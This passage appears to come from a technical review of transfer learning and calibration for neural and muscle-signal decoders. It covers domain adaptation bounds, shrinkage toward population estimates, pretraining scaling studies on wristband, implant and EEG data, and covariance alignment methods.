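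In their example, the signal is a single number. In the source it is uniform between −1 and 0, and the correct output is 1 above −½. In the target it is uniform between 1 and 2, and the correct output is 1 below 1½. A decoder that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either, so λ = 0. Adding 1 to every source signal and subtracting 1 from every target signal makes both uniform between 0 and 1, so their distributions match. But the source's correct output is now 1 above ½, and the target's is 1 up to ½. The two correct outputs differ at every signal value, so any decoder of the transformed signal gets exactly one of them wrong, and λ = 1.

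One decoder could have served both people, but the matching has turned them into a pair of swapped users. Subtracting each person's average signal would do the same thing here. Removing a constant offset is harmless when the offset carries no information about the task, but here it distinguished a high signal in one person from a high signal in the other. Unlabelled data can't show whether an offset carries such information.

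Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies when people differ in how often they intend each output. Write d_JS(Y) for the distance between the source's and target's output frequencies, and d_JS(Z) for the distance between their transformed signals. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 to 1. If d_JS(Y) is at least as large as d_JS(Z), then any decoder h of the transformed signals satisfies

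ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y) − d_JS(Z))².

Suppose earlier users swiped and pinched equally often, and the new user pinches 80% of the time. If the decoder receives identically distributed signals from both, the theorem implies that its error rates on the earlier users and the new user must add up to at least 0.037. Counting the errors directly gives a much stronger bound of 0.3. Because the signals are identically distributed, the decoder must output "pinch" equally often for both. If it does so 50% of the time, it is wrong on at least 30% of the new user's gestures. Any other rate causes errors on the earlier users, and the two error rates still total at least 0.3. The theorem is general but, as its authors acknowledge, not always tight.

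The researchers looked for this effect in three collections of handwritten digit images, each with a different mix of digits. They trained a network to classify one collection (the source) while making its internal features for those images indistinguishable from its features for another collection (the target). In all four pairings they plotted, accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source's training data kept improving. This is consistent with the theorem, though the experiment didn't isolate the different mixes of digits as the cause.

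Without labels, engineers cannot tell when to stop aligning the decoder to a new user, because every measure they have keeps improving even after accuracy starts to fall. A few labelled trials would show when accuracy peaks. Laboratory tests will rarely reveal the problem because they use a fixed mix of prompts.

### What no amount of unlabelled data can settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that avoiding these failures without labelled target data requires both a small divergence and a small λ. If both are small, training on the source works. If only one is, then assuming covariate shift as well is not enough. For any method, and any amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data, there is a target on which, with probability at least one half, the method is wrong at least half the time.

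The proof constructs two possible targets with identical unlabelled signals and opposite correct outputs. The method receives the same input in both cases, so its errors on the two add up to 1, and at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. The swapped neurons are a simple example of the same argument.

One of the paper's examples shows why covariate shift doesn't help, even though it requires every signal to mean the same thing in both domains. In the example, closely spaced points on a line are numbered in order. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no signal occurs in both domains. The two distributions are almost indistinguishable to a decoder that applies a threshold, yet such a decoder trained on the source is wrong almost everywhere on the target.

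Strictly speaking, covariate shift assumes only that identical signals call for the same output, and no two people ever produce exactly the same 512 numbers. When engineers say that a pinch looks the same in two people, they mean that *similar* signals call for the same output. That is a claim about decoders of limited complexity, and a small λ expresses it better than covariate shift does.

The paper also examines reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target's. Suppose the source's signals are uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct output is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The new user's signals all fall between 0.9 and 1. The best single threshold for the source outputs 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, misclassifying only the top tenth of signals. Reweighting uses only that top tenth, where the source's correct output is 1, so the decoder learns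 to output 1 there. This cuts the error from 100% to zero if the new user also means 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if the new user means 0. Distinguishing these cases requires labelled data, and one trial is enough.

These results show the limits of calibration without prompts in the worst case, so they don't imply that unlabelled alignment usually fails. Aligning 44 people's EEG, for example, raised accuracy by several percentage points without any labels. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of samples needed grows without limit as the set of possible signals grows. They also describe settings in which most of those samples can be unlabelled target data, and the number of labelled source examples needed is only what ordinary learning requires. For a decoder, hours of passive wear could then replace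 some of the earlier users' labelled data, but only if the assumptions hold.

### What one of the new user's labels is worth

The Ben-David bound for a decoder trained on earlier users' data never falls below 2A, however much of that data there is. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe) shows that this is often too pessimistic. The paper mostly studies the case where the same decoder in the class is best for both the source and the target.

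Suppose the earlier users' signals are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the new user's between 0 and 1, and the correct output switches at ½ for everybody. The interval from 0 to 1 contains all of the new user's signals but only half of the others', so ½ d_HΔH = ½ and the bound is useless. But half of the earlier users' examples fall in the new user's range, and each of those is as informative as one of the new user's own, so the only loss is a factor of two in sample size.

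To capture this, Hanneke and Kpotufe measure how much a decoder's mistakes on the source reveal about its mistakes on the target. Let E_S(h) be the amount by which h's error on the source exceeds the best possible in the class, and E_T(h) the same for the target. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which some constant C satisfies

E_T(h)^ρ ≤ C × E_S(h) for every h in the class.

If C = 1 and ρ = 1, a decoder within 1% of the best on earlier users is also within 1% of the best on the new user. If ρ = 2 instead, it may be 10% worse than the best on the new user, because 0.1² = 0.01.

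ρ is large when earlier users rarely produced signals near the boundary between two outputs. For example, if few of them swiped slowly, a decoder can put the boundary between a slow swipe and rest in the wrong place and lose hardly any accuracy on them. It will be much less accurate for a new user who always swipes slowly. Transfer in the other direction can be easy, since data from someone who produces many borderline signals locates the boundary well for everyone. Symmetric measures such as d_HΔH don't capture this asymmetry.

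When the labels contain little noise, the smallest excess error that any method can guarantee is, up to constants and logarithms,

min{(d/m_S)^(1/ρ), d/m_T}.

Setting the two parts equal shows that m_S source labels are worth about d × (m_S/d)^(1/ρ) target labels. With d = 100, 10,000 source labels are worth 10,000 target labels at ρ = 1, about 1,000 at ρ = 2 and about 320 at ρ = 4. At ρ = 2, doubling the pool's worth takes four times as many source labels. Unlike in the Ben-David bound, a large enough pool stays useful however many target labels there are.

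The exponent can also be below 1, which makes a source label worth more than a target label. This happens if the source's signals are concentrated around the boundary. Cleaner source labels can have the same effect, and Hanneke and Kpotufe mention controlled laboratory data as a source for a noisier real-world target. Something similar could happen when the earlier users were attentive volunteers and the new user is a patient who tires during calibration and misses some prompts.

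Nobody knows ρ for a new user in advance, but the method that achieves the best rate doesn't require it. The method first finds the decoder that does best on the new user's few labels. It then keeps every decoder in the class whose error on those labels isn't significantly higher, and from that set chooses the one with the lowest error on the earlier users. A few labels rule out few decoders, so the earlier users' data almost entirely determine the choice. As labels accumulate, the set shrinks and the new user's data come to determine it instead.

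This describes few-shot calibration better than the weighted mixture with its abrupt switch. But the guarantee is only as good, up to constants, as the one from the better of the two datasets alone, so it can't explain why a pool and seven trials together achieve what neither could separately. It also depends on d. If the best decoders for the source and the new user differ, the source's side of the guarantee includes an extra term equal to the source decoder's excess error on the new user. For swapped neurons that term is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the only useful guarantee comes from the new user's labels, and it doesn't use the knowledge that there are two arrangements.

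### Starting from the decoder alone

Both the weighted mixture and the method of Hanneke and Kpotufe require the earlier users' recordings at calibration time, but engineers often have only the pretrained decoder. Kuzborskij and Orabona (2018) analyse this case, which they call hypothesis transfer learning, in *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses*. The learner receives one or more pretrained predictors and m labelled target examples, but no source data.

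In the simplest version, the pretrained decoder is a vector of weights w_src and calibration finds the weights w that minimise

(1/m) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)² + μ‖w − w_src‖².

The second term penalises moving away from the pretrained weights, and μ sets how strongly. With few examples, the decoder stays close to those weights and moves only as far as the new user's data justify. Researchers have used this method for tasks such as classifying muscle signals. Briefly fine-tuning a pretrained network is a similar idea, but the theorems cover only linear corrections added to fixed predictors.

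The results depend on R_src, the pretrained predictor's average loss on the new user before calibration. With the regularisation held fixed and constants dropped, the gap between the loss on the calibration data and the loss on future data shrinks roughly as

√(R_src/m) + 1/m.

If R_src = 0.05, the fast 1/m term is the larger term up to about 20 examples. At 100 examples the expression is about 0.03, compared with 0.11 for a useless predictor with R_src = 1. If R_src = 0, the two losses are equal and there is nothing to learn. A bad starting point does no lasting harm, because the guarantee falls back to the ordinary 1/√m rate.

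This matches calibration closely. The decoder's zero-shot performance predicts how reliable a small calibration set will be, and engineers can estimate R_src, the source-trained decoder's error on the new user, from the first few labelled trials. Kuzborskij and Orabona also connect hypothesis transfer to the Ben-David bound, which puts an upper limit on R_src. The bound therefore describes the decoder's error before calibration, and hypothesis transfer describes how much each new label then helps.

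Hypothesis transfer can also succeed when λ is large, because it uses target labels. In the theorem, the pretrained predictor can be multiplied by any weight β of limited size, including a negative one. If the straight decoder outputs +1 for left and −1 for right, then β = −1 turns it into the correct decoder for a swapped user. The reversed decoder's R_src is as low for that user as the original decoder's would be for a straight user, and a few labelled trials are enough to choose the sign. With several pretrained decoders, calibration can choose a weight for each.

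That works because reversing the output is one of the adjustments the method allows. If the new user's electrodes had been shuffled among 256 positions, no weighting of the old decoder's output would undo the shuffling. The engineers would have to adjust the input layer, which this theorem doesn't cover. The guarantee also limits only the gap between calibration loss and future loss, so a correction that is too simple for the new user can have a small gap and still decode badly.

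## How the pool of earlier users sets the value of calibration

The single-source bounds and hypothesis transfer both treat all earlier users as one source, so neither accounts for how much those users differed. Engineers with recordings from many people can measure that variation and use it to decide how far a new user's trials should move the decoder.

### The population as a few extra trials

Suppose users differ in one number, θ, such as the signal strength that best separates a pinch from rest. Engineers have estimated its population mean θ₀ and variance τ² from earlier users. A new user, drawn at random from the same population, provides n calibration trials, each of which measures their θ with independent noise of variance σ².

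The engineers could use the average of the trials, x̄, whose expected squared error is σ²/n. Or they could ignore the trials and use θ₀, whose expected squared error is τ². A weighted average does better than either:

θ̂ = w x̄ + (1 − w) θ₀.

Noise in the trials contributes w²σ²/n to the error, and the user's distance from the population mean contributes (1 − w)²τ². The sum is smallest when wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², which gives

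w = nτ²/(nτ² + σ²)

and leaves an expected squared error of

τ²σ²/(nτ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each person's own average towards the population mean. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, the average of four trials gets a weight of 0.5 and the remaining error is 0.5. The error would be 1 with either the population mean alone or the four trials alone.

Dividing the top and bottom of the error formula by τ² gives σ²/(n + σ²/τ²), which is the error of an average over n + σ²/τ² trials. The population is therefore worth σ²/τ² of the new user's own trials, which is four in this example. That number doesn't depend on how many trials the user provides, so the population helps a lot when n is small and very little once n is large.

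| Trials | Weight on the user's own data | Error from trials alone | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.063 | 0.059 |

Data from earlier users helps most when users are alike and trials are noisy. If τ² were 100 instead of 1, that data would be worth only a twenty-fifth of a trial.

With one parameter and a squared loss, the penalised fit that Kuzborskij and Orabona analyse gives the same estimate, and its penalty μ corresponds to σ²/(nτ²). Earlier users therefore provide the starting point and show how strongly to penalise moving away from it. The penalty should be inversely proportional to the number of trials, n.

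### Users who differ in several ways

Real decoders have many parameters. A linear decoder with 512 inputs has 512 weights, and fitting them from scratch by least squares on n labelled trials adds an error of about 512σ²/n to the unavoidable noise variance σ². The new user would need to provide about 5,120 trials to reduce the added error to 0.1σ².

The theory of multitask learning, which studies how to learn related problems together, addresses how much of this work users can share. Suppose each user's 512 weights are a mixture of the same five patterns, in different proportions. Once the patterns are known from earlier users' data, the new user's trials only have to determine five proportions. The added error is then about 5σ²/n, and 50 trials are enough.

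More generally, take N earlier users with m trials each, and let k be the number of ways users can differ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the added error is

σ² (C/(Nm) + k/n),

where C is the complexity of the part that everyone shares. Here C is about 512 × 5 = 2,560, the number of values in the five patterns. The size of the model appears only in the first term, and the earlier users' data pay for it. The labels that a new user must provide grow with k, or only with the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements in cases like the two neurons.

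This result requires the earlier users to be varied. A thousand hours of recordings from four people can't reveal five patterns, because four people's weights span at most four dimensions. The new user must also be a mixture of the same patterns. If every implanted electrode adds its own unknown, because it sits beside an unpredictable neuron, then the number of unknowns, k, grows with the number of electrodes, and a larger pool of earlier users doesn't reduce it.

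Meta-learning theory treats each user as a separate learning problem and uses earlier users to choose the learning procedure. In shrinkage, a simple case, earlier users provide θ₀, τ² and σ², which determine how to combine the population estimate with any number of trials from a new user. Estimating τ² requires repeated trials from several people, because otherwise engineers can't separate differences between people from noise within each person.

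### What a larger pool can and cannot do

Under the population model, calibration reduces error less as the pool of earlier users grows. With N earlier users, each measured precisely, the estimate of θ₀ has variance τ²/N, so a new user starts with an error of τ²(1 + 1/N). In the running example, four trials cut the error from 2 to 0.67 when there is one earlier user, from 1.1 to 0.52 when there are ten, and from 1 to 0.5 when there are infinitely many. The reduction is therefore 1.33 with one earlier user and still 0.5 with an infinite pool.

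The benefit of adding more data shrinks faster for other people's data than for the user's own. With one earlier user, a single calibration trial lowers the error as much as recruiting two more people would. With three earlier users, a single trial lowers the error more than any number of additional people could.

Atypical users should gain most from calibration. After four trials, the expected error for a user two standard deviations from the mean falls from 4 to 1.25. For a user exactly at the mean, it rises from 0 to 0.25, because the population estimate was already exact and calibration only adds noise. If θ follows a bell curve, about 44% of users are close enough to the mean that four trials make them slightly worse off on average. After 64 trials, that share is about 19%.

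Under the model, pooling data from more earlier users also cannot bring a new user's starting error below τ². A decoder can lower that floor if it uses a measurable property of the user's unlabelled signal that correlates with their θ. With correlation ρ, the floor can fall to τ²(1 − ρ²), which is 0.19τ² when ρ = 0.9. A network that processes a long enough stretch of signal might learn to detect such a property without being designed to.

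When some users have swapped neurons, the input alone doesn't show whether a new user is one of them, as long as users move left and right equally often. If half the population is swapped, a decoder trained on any number of earlier users is wrong half the time on a new user. A few labels from the new user bring the error down to 20%.

### Scaling curves from thousands of wrists

To test how the size of the training pool affects zero-shot decoding, Kaifosh and Reardon trained muscle-signal decoders on different numbers of people and measured the error on people outside the pool. For each of three tasks, they fitted the error with a curve that has a constant, a term that falls with the number of people, and a term that falls with the size of the network. In the table, N is the number of people in hundreds and D is the number of network parameters in millions.

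| Task | Error measure | Fitted curve | Largest pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist movement | Average error in angular velocity, degrees per second | 0.0 + 10.3N^−0.04 + 0.02D^−0.7 | About 130 people |
| Nine hand gestures | Gestures misclassified, % | 3.5 + 11.4N^−0.34 + 1.8D^−0.17 | 4,800 people |
| Handwriting | Characters wrong, % | 2.1 + 26.1N^−0.36 + 3.6D^−4.04 | 6,527 people |

For handwriting, the share of characters decoded wrongly falls from about 45% with 25 people in the pool to about 8% with 6,527. Halving the part of the error that depends on the pool takes about seven times as many people for handwriting and nearly eight times as many for gestures. In the one-parameter model, it takes twice as many. The observed decline may be slower because people differ in many ways, some of them rare, so each new group of recruits adds styles of movement or anatomy that earlier groups lacked.

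The wrist curve is nearly flat, falling from about 11.0 degrees per second with 20 people to 10.2 with 130. Its second term has an exponent of 0.04 and changes so little with pool size that it is almost a constant, so the fitted constant of zero doesn't mean that a large enough pool would eliminate the error.

The constants of 3.5% and 2.1% for the other two tasks look like the predicted floor, but they are extrapolated well beyond the data. Each constant also includes error that calibration wouldn't remove, because some participants perform the wrong gesture and some signals are ambiguous for everybody. The curves can't separate this error from the error caused by differences between people, which calibration could remove.

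The engineers also designed the network to handle one difference between users, so it didn't have to learn this from the training data. A wristband can sit slightly rotated, so the wrist and handwriting decoders process each signal three times, once as recorded and once shifted by one electrode in each direction, and average the results. The rest of the network then has fewer differences between users to handle.

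### Twenty minutes of one person's handwriting

To measure what calibration adds, Kaifosh and Reardon fine-tuned the handwriting decoder for each of 40 people who were not in the training pool. They adjusted all of the network's parameters, using 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 minutes of the person's labelled data. They tested each personalised decoder on three other sessions from the same person, in which the person wrote on a surface while seated, on their leg while seated, and on their leg while standing.

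Calibration reduced the average error for every pool size and every amount of data. As predicted, it helped less when the pool was larger, both in percentage points and relative to the starting error. It still helped after pretraining on more than 6,000 people, so even that pool had not brought the decoder's error as low as it could go for each person.

The amount of other people's data that a minute of the new person's data could replace also rose, as predicted. For a decoder pretrained on 25 people, or 1,900 minutes of recordings, 20 minutes of the new person's data lowered the error as much as 14,000 more minutes from other people. For a decoder pretrained on 200 people, about one minute of the new person's data was enough to match 14,000 minutes from others. So each minute from the new person replaced about 700 minutes from others in the first case and about 14,000 in the second. Part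 of the increase is probably because the first minute of calibration is more useful than the twentieth.

The researchers searched for the fine-tuning learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, that worked best with pools of different sizes. The best rate fell as the pool grew, and for 6,527 people it was about a tenth of the value for 25. When the starting point is better, fine-tuning should move the parameters less, just as w should be smaller when the starting error is smaller.

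Calibration helped most for the people on whom the pooled decoder made the most errors. The correlation between a person's error before calibration and their relative improvement was between 0.45 and 0.71, depending on the size of the pool. This is evidence that much of their error came from being atypical. If their signals had simply been noisier than other people's, calibration would have helped them less.

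Fine-tuning made the decoder worse for some people who already had low error, which shrinkage also predicts for typical users. With the largest pool, it improved the decoder for 35 of the 40 people. Stopping the fine-tuning early prevented most of the declines, but the researchers chose the stopping point using the test data. In practice, the user would have to provide extra labelled data to choose it.

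Kaifosh and Reardon give two values for the benefit of 20 minutes of calibration after pretraining on the full pool, 16% and 8.35%, and do not reconcile them. The 16% is the change in the whole group's error. They call it an improvement in median performance, but their figure and methods describe averages over people. The 8.35% is the median of individual people's relative improvements.

The median improvement can differ from the drop in the group's average error because people with high error contribute most to the average and also improve most. Suppose three people get 5%, 5% and 30% of characters wrong, and calibration lowers these to 4.6%, 4.6% and 24%. The median person improves by 8%, but the group's average error falls by 17%. So a typical new user can expect the 8.35% improvement, while the total number of errors falls by 16%.

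The researchers also tried each person's decoder on the other 39. It beat the pooled decoder in only 7% of pairs, and the typical person did 8.86% worse with decoders personalised to others. This is negative transfer, which the population model explains. Calibration moves the decoder a fraction w of the way towards one person's data. The expected squared error is then τ²(1 − w) for that person and τ²(1 + w) for anyone else, so the harm to a stranger equals the benefit to the owner. The measured harm of 8.86% and benefit of 8.35% are nearly equal, but they are based on character errors rather than squared errors, so the match may be partly luck.

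These predictions all assume that the new user comes from the same population as the earlier ones. The wristband's training data came from able-bodied people, and Kaifosh and Reardon say it is unclear whether the decoders will work for people with motor disabilities. A user with muscle weakness may be several standard deviations from the volunteers' mean. If so, a value of τ² estimated from the volunteers would give too little weight to that user's own trials, which this user needs more than others do.

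### Two thousand hours of implant recordings

The pool helps much less with implanted electrodes. Ye and colleagues pretrained versions of their decoder NDT3 on 1.5 to 2,000 hours of recordings, then fine-tuned each version on new datasets. More pretraining helped on average across 31 combinations of dataset and amount of data. But once a new subject had provided about 1.5 hours of data, a decoder trained from scratch on that data did as well as the pretrained ones.

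More data from the new subject kept improving decoding beyond that point, so decoding had not reached the limit set by the signals. Shrinkage behaves this way when the population is as informative as a fixed, fairly small amount of the user's own data. The benefit also varied by dataset. It appeared at every amount of data for a person trying to move two cursors, but was unclear for a monkey reaching for targets at its own pace.

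Ye and colleagues started with 1.5 hours of data from a test monkey. Adding 200 hours from more than ten other monkeys did not improve decoding, but adding 200 hours from earlier experiments with the same monkey improved it slightly.

A network with 45 million parameters did worse on the test monkey when pretrained on a pool of 2,000 hours than on a pool of 200. With 350 million parameters, the larger pool no longer hurt performance, but it still didn't improve on what the same monkey's 200 hours had achieved. In the tests on new subjects, the 350-million-parameter network was not significantly better when pretrained on 2,000 hours than on 200.

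Pretraining on the pool also did not give NDT3 a regularity that holds across subjects. When a monkey pushes in eight directions, the neural activity for those directions forms a ring in the same order as the directions. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned NDT3 on three of the directions and tested it on the other five. With or without pretraining, it mostly predicted pushes in the directions it had trained on. A simple linear decoder using a two-dimensional projection of the activity predicted roughly the right direction for all eight. In terms of multitask theory, this structure should have been part of what all subjects share, so that a new subject's labels wouldn't need to cover every direction.

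Ye and colleagues do not determine whether the limit comes from neural data or from their network design. They conclude in their published abstract that scaling up this kind of network seems unlikely to overcome differences in what the sensors record.

Results in mice are more favourable to pooling. In *BrainWideBench*, Andre, Mahato and colleagues (2026) pretrained networks on recordings from 126 mice and tested them on 13 others. All the mice did the same task, turning a wheel to move an image on a screen, in laboratories that used the same equipment and protocol. The researchers used the first 40% of each new mouse's session for training, the next 20% for choosing settings and the last 40% for testing. A session lasted about 1.4 hours, so each network had roughly half an hour of training data from the new animal.

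In eight tests of decoding the mouse's behaviour, pretraining improved the average rank of a network called POYO from 4.80 to 2.53, where 1 is best, although the pretrained version was also trained on all the tests together. Another network's average rank improved from 6.80 to 3.58 with pretraining. Both networks had well under 1.5 hours of new data, the range in which pretraining also helped NDT3.

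The comparison is closer when the decoder trained on one animal has a better design. A small convolutional network, trained and tuned separately on each session, had an average rank of 3.74, and three of the four pretrained networks beat it. The pretrained networks that had trained on decoding behaviour did better than those that had only learned to predict missing neural activity.

Lachi, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Neural Motor Decoding via Decoupled Behavioral Pretraining*, found an even stronger single-session decoder. They tested the decoders in three tasks, on monkeys whose data had not been used in pretraining. The table gives the share of the variance in movement or force that each decoder explained.

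| Decoder | Reaching from a centre point | Reaching to random targets | Pushing with the wrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network, one session only | 0.910 | 0.784 | 0.789 |
| Best of four pretrained networks | 0.903 | 0.773 | 0.780 |

The recurrent network beat every pretrained network in all three tasks, though by at most about 0.01. The researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for the recurrent network in each of the 23 test sessions, while each pretrained network used one fixed combination throughout. So in this experiment, pretraining reduced the tuning needed but did not improve accuracy. That reduction still matters for patients, because a clinic can't easily repeat a long search for every new user.

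Given this result, part of the pretrained NDT3's advantage below 1.5 hours may come from weak baselines rather than from pretraining. Ye and colleagues compared it with a linear decoder, an earlier network, and NDT3 trained from scratch, but not with a tuned recurrent network.

Lachi and colleagues also tested what a decoder learns from the pool. They pretrained part of a decoder on recordings of movement alone, then fitted the rest to one session from the new monkey. This decoder matched, and sometimes beat, one of the same type pretrained on about seven hours of neural recordings paired with movement. Movements follow similar patterns in every monkey, while the neurons beside each electrode differ. Much of the benefit of pooling may therefore come from learning the patterns of arm movement, which researchers can record without surgery.

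No implant study has included 6,000 people, so the contrast with the wristband has two possible explanations. Implants may differ between people in more ways than wristbands do, or the implant pools may be too small and too narrow. The shuffled-channel experiment supports the first explanation, because it reproduced the poor transfer between monkeys without changing the amount of data.

### Telling the decoder where the electrodes are

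One way to lower the floor is to give the decoder information about the user that doesn't come from labelled trials. Tang and colleagues built MAPA, a network for electrodes on or in the brain, to use the anatomical region of each electrode contact and the contacts' positions relative to one another. Doctors know the regions from brain scans. The pretrained network improved decoding in every person tested when it had both kinds of information. When the researchers removed both, it made decoding slightly worse than using no pretrained network, in tests within a person and across people.

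The reduction from 3,500 labelled trials to 164 applied to labels from the one anchor person, not from new users, and the score with 164 trials was close to chance (0.5). The researchers also used half of each test session, with its labels, to choose how strongly to penalise large weights.

For the two people whose recordings were absent from both pretraining and fitting, the average score rose from 0.558 to 0.570. Performance varied widely by task. Scores for detecting whether someone in a film was speaking rose from 0.719 to 0.779, but scores for the brightness of the picture fell from 0.517 to 0.495, no better than guessing. Across people, the improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and no result could have been with only five test subjects.

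### Large EEG models and small ones

EEG requires no surgery, so it has far larger pools of people, and several groups have used their data to train "foundation models", which are large networks pretrained on varied data for many tasks. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of these models on 54 datasets, mostly by testing on people outside the training set. Five of the ten beat EEGConformer, a network trained only on the task at hand, with the pretrained network frozen and only a simple classifier fitted on top. Seven beat it with the whole network fine-tuned.

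Lu and colleagues also examined which features of pretraining were associated with better results. Larger models and models pretrained on more datasets ranked higher. The number of people and the hours of recording had weaker associations. This fits the theory's requirement for variety, since data from a thousand people recorded in one laboratory on one task may vary in fewer ways than data from a hundred people recorded in ten laboratories. But the evidence is correlational and covers only ten models, and the newer models tended to do better for other reasons too.

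The labelled examples in the study's few-shot test came from the training subjects, so the test shows how many labels the pool must contain, not how many a new user must provide for calibration.

Simpler methods are often competitive with foundation models. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) tested three foundation models and two classical classifiers on 11 clinical tasks, always on new patients. LaBraM, a foundation model, was best at separating abnormal from normal recordings, with a balanced accuracy of 0.838 against 0.722 for the better classical method. A linear classifier was best at detecting mild brain injury, with 0.813 against 0.740. On sleep stages, the classical methods scored about 0.66 and none of the foundation models exceeded 0.2, possibly because the sleep recordings used channels absent from pretraining.

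Most of these tasks are diagnoses, for which calibration is impossible because the only label a patient could provide is the diagnosis itself. The error that remains after pooling data from earlier patients therefore can't be reduced, unless the patient's unlabelled signals provide more information.

Differences between people can be much larger than differences between models. *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026) reports the error for each held-out person in an alertness dataset. The average error was 0.229 for ShallowConv, a small specialist network, and 0.234 and 0.240 for two versions of EEGPT, a pretrained network. But one person's error was between 0.11 and 0.17 with each of the models listed, and another's was between 0.37 and 0.53.

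The largest public test of pooling without calibration was the 2025 *EEG Foundation Challenge* (Aristimunha, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a competition that offered teams 128-channel recordings from more than 3,000 people aged 5 to 21. The two tasks were to predict how quickly a new person would respond on each trial of a visual test and to predict a new person's score on a measure of mental health problems. The organisers tested the submissions on people whose recordings they had never released.

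The organizers scored each entry by its typical error divided by the standard deviation of the true values, so a score of 1.0 is no better than always guessing the average (*Zero-Shot Neural Priors for Generalizable Cross-Subject and Cross-Task EEG Decoding*, 2026). A group from KU Leuven won the response-time task (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *EEG Foundation Challenge 2025 winner*). The 2025 EEG Organizing Committee (2025) reported that the teams in fifth to tenth place scored between 0.914 and 0.930, which means they explained about 15% of the variance in response times. The three winners of the mental health task scored 0.978, 0.985 and 0.988, and the best of them explained about 4% of the variance.

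A pool of thousands therefore left almost all of the error. For response times, that could be because people's brain signals differ in ways the pool can't resolve, or because two seconds of EEG contain little information about how fast anyone will respond. The competition gave teams no labelled trials from the new people, so its results can't distinguish these explanations. A few minutes of labelled trials from each person would have distinguished them, since calibration removes only the error caused by differences between people.

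## Aligning a new user's signals without labels

Engineers can use a new user's unlabelled signals to make that person's data resemble earlier users' data before decoding it. Lopes and colleagues did this by rescaling each person's EEG by its own average covariance, which raised accuracy by several percentage points. But unlabelled signals alone can't guarantee success, so every such method relies on an assumption about how people differ and fails when that assumption is false.

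### Giving everyone the same average covariance

Write one trial of EEG as a matrix X with a row for each electrode and a column for each time step. Its covariance, XXᵀ divided by the number of time steps, contains the power at each electrode and shows how the electrodes vary together. Euclidean alignment averages the covariances of all of a person's trials to get a matrix R, then replaces every trial X with

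X̃ = R^(−1/2) X.

The transformed trials have an average covariance of R^(−1/2) R R^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix. Every electrode then has an average power of 1, and the electrodes are uncorrelated on average. Engineers apply this transform using each earlier user's own R before training and the new user's R before decoding.

Suppose a decoder uses two electrodes, with electrode 1 on the left of the head and electrode 2 on the right. Imagining a hand movement lowers the power of a brain rhythm on the opposite side of the head. In this example, the source under electrode 1 has a power of 1.5 when a person imagines moving the left hand and 0.5 when they imagine moving the right, and the source under electrode 2 has the opposite pattern. For earlier users, each electrode records only the source beneath it, so the decoder learns to answer "left hand" when the power at electrode 1 exceeds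 1.

The new user's skull spreads the signals more widely. Each electrode picks up its own source at double strength plus the other source at normal strength. The power at electrode 1 is then 4 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 6.5 on left-hand trials and 4 × 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.5 on right-hand trials. Both exceed 1, so the decoder always answers "left hand".

| New user's trials | Power at electrode 1 | Power at electrode 2 | Covariance between them |
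|---|---|---|---|
| Left hand | 6.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Right hand | 3.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Average (R) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Left hand after alignment | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right hand after alignment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

For this R, the matrix R^(−1/2) has 2/3 on its diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. If source 1 has the value 1 and source 2 has the value 0, the electrodes read 2 and 1, and alignment turns them into 1 and 0. Alignment has undone the mixing, so the old decoder now gets every trial right.

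Alignment works in this example because the new user's mixing differs from the earlier users' in a way that affects R. If the new user's electrodes had instead recorded the sources cleanly but with the two cables swapped, R would already be the identity matrix, so alignment would change nothing and the decoder would be wrong on every trial.

Unequal class proportions also cause errors. Suppose another new user has no unusual mixing but imagines the left hand on 80% of trials. The average power at electrode 1 is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3, and alignment divides by it. That has the same effect as raising the decoder's threshold from 1 to 1.3, which is much closer to the left-hand value of 1.5. If the power varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.3, alignment raises the error rate from about 5% to about 20% for a user who needed no correction.

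### A different kind of average

An arithmetic average is sensitive to outliers. If an electrode's power is 1 on three trials and 100 on a fourth because the person blinked, the arithmetic mean is about 26, while the geometric mean is about 3.2. Riemannian alignment uses the equivalent of a geometric mean for covariance matrices. It measures the distance between two of them as

δ(C₁, C₂) = ‖log(C₁^(−1/2) C₂ C₁^(−1/2))‖,

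where log is the matrix logarithm and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With one electrode, this is just |ln(C₂/C₁)|. The person's average C̄ is the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to their trials. A computer has to find it by repeated approximation, and then uses it in place of R.

This distance stays the same when one mixing matrix transforms both covariances. Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024) use this in *SPDIM* to prove when re-centring works. They model a person's EEG as x = Az, where z is the activity of brain sources and A is that person's invertible mixing matrix. They assume that the logarithm of the sources' covariance depends linearly on the intended output, plus noise, and that A can scale the sources differently for each person but rotates them in the same way for everyone.

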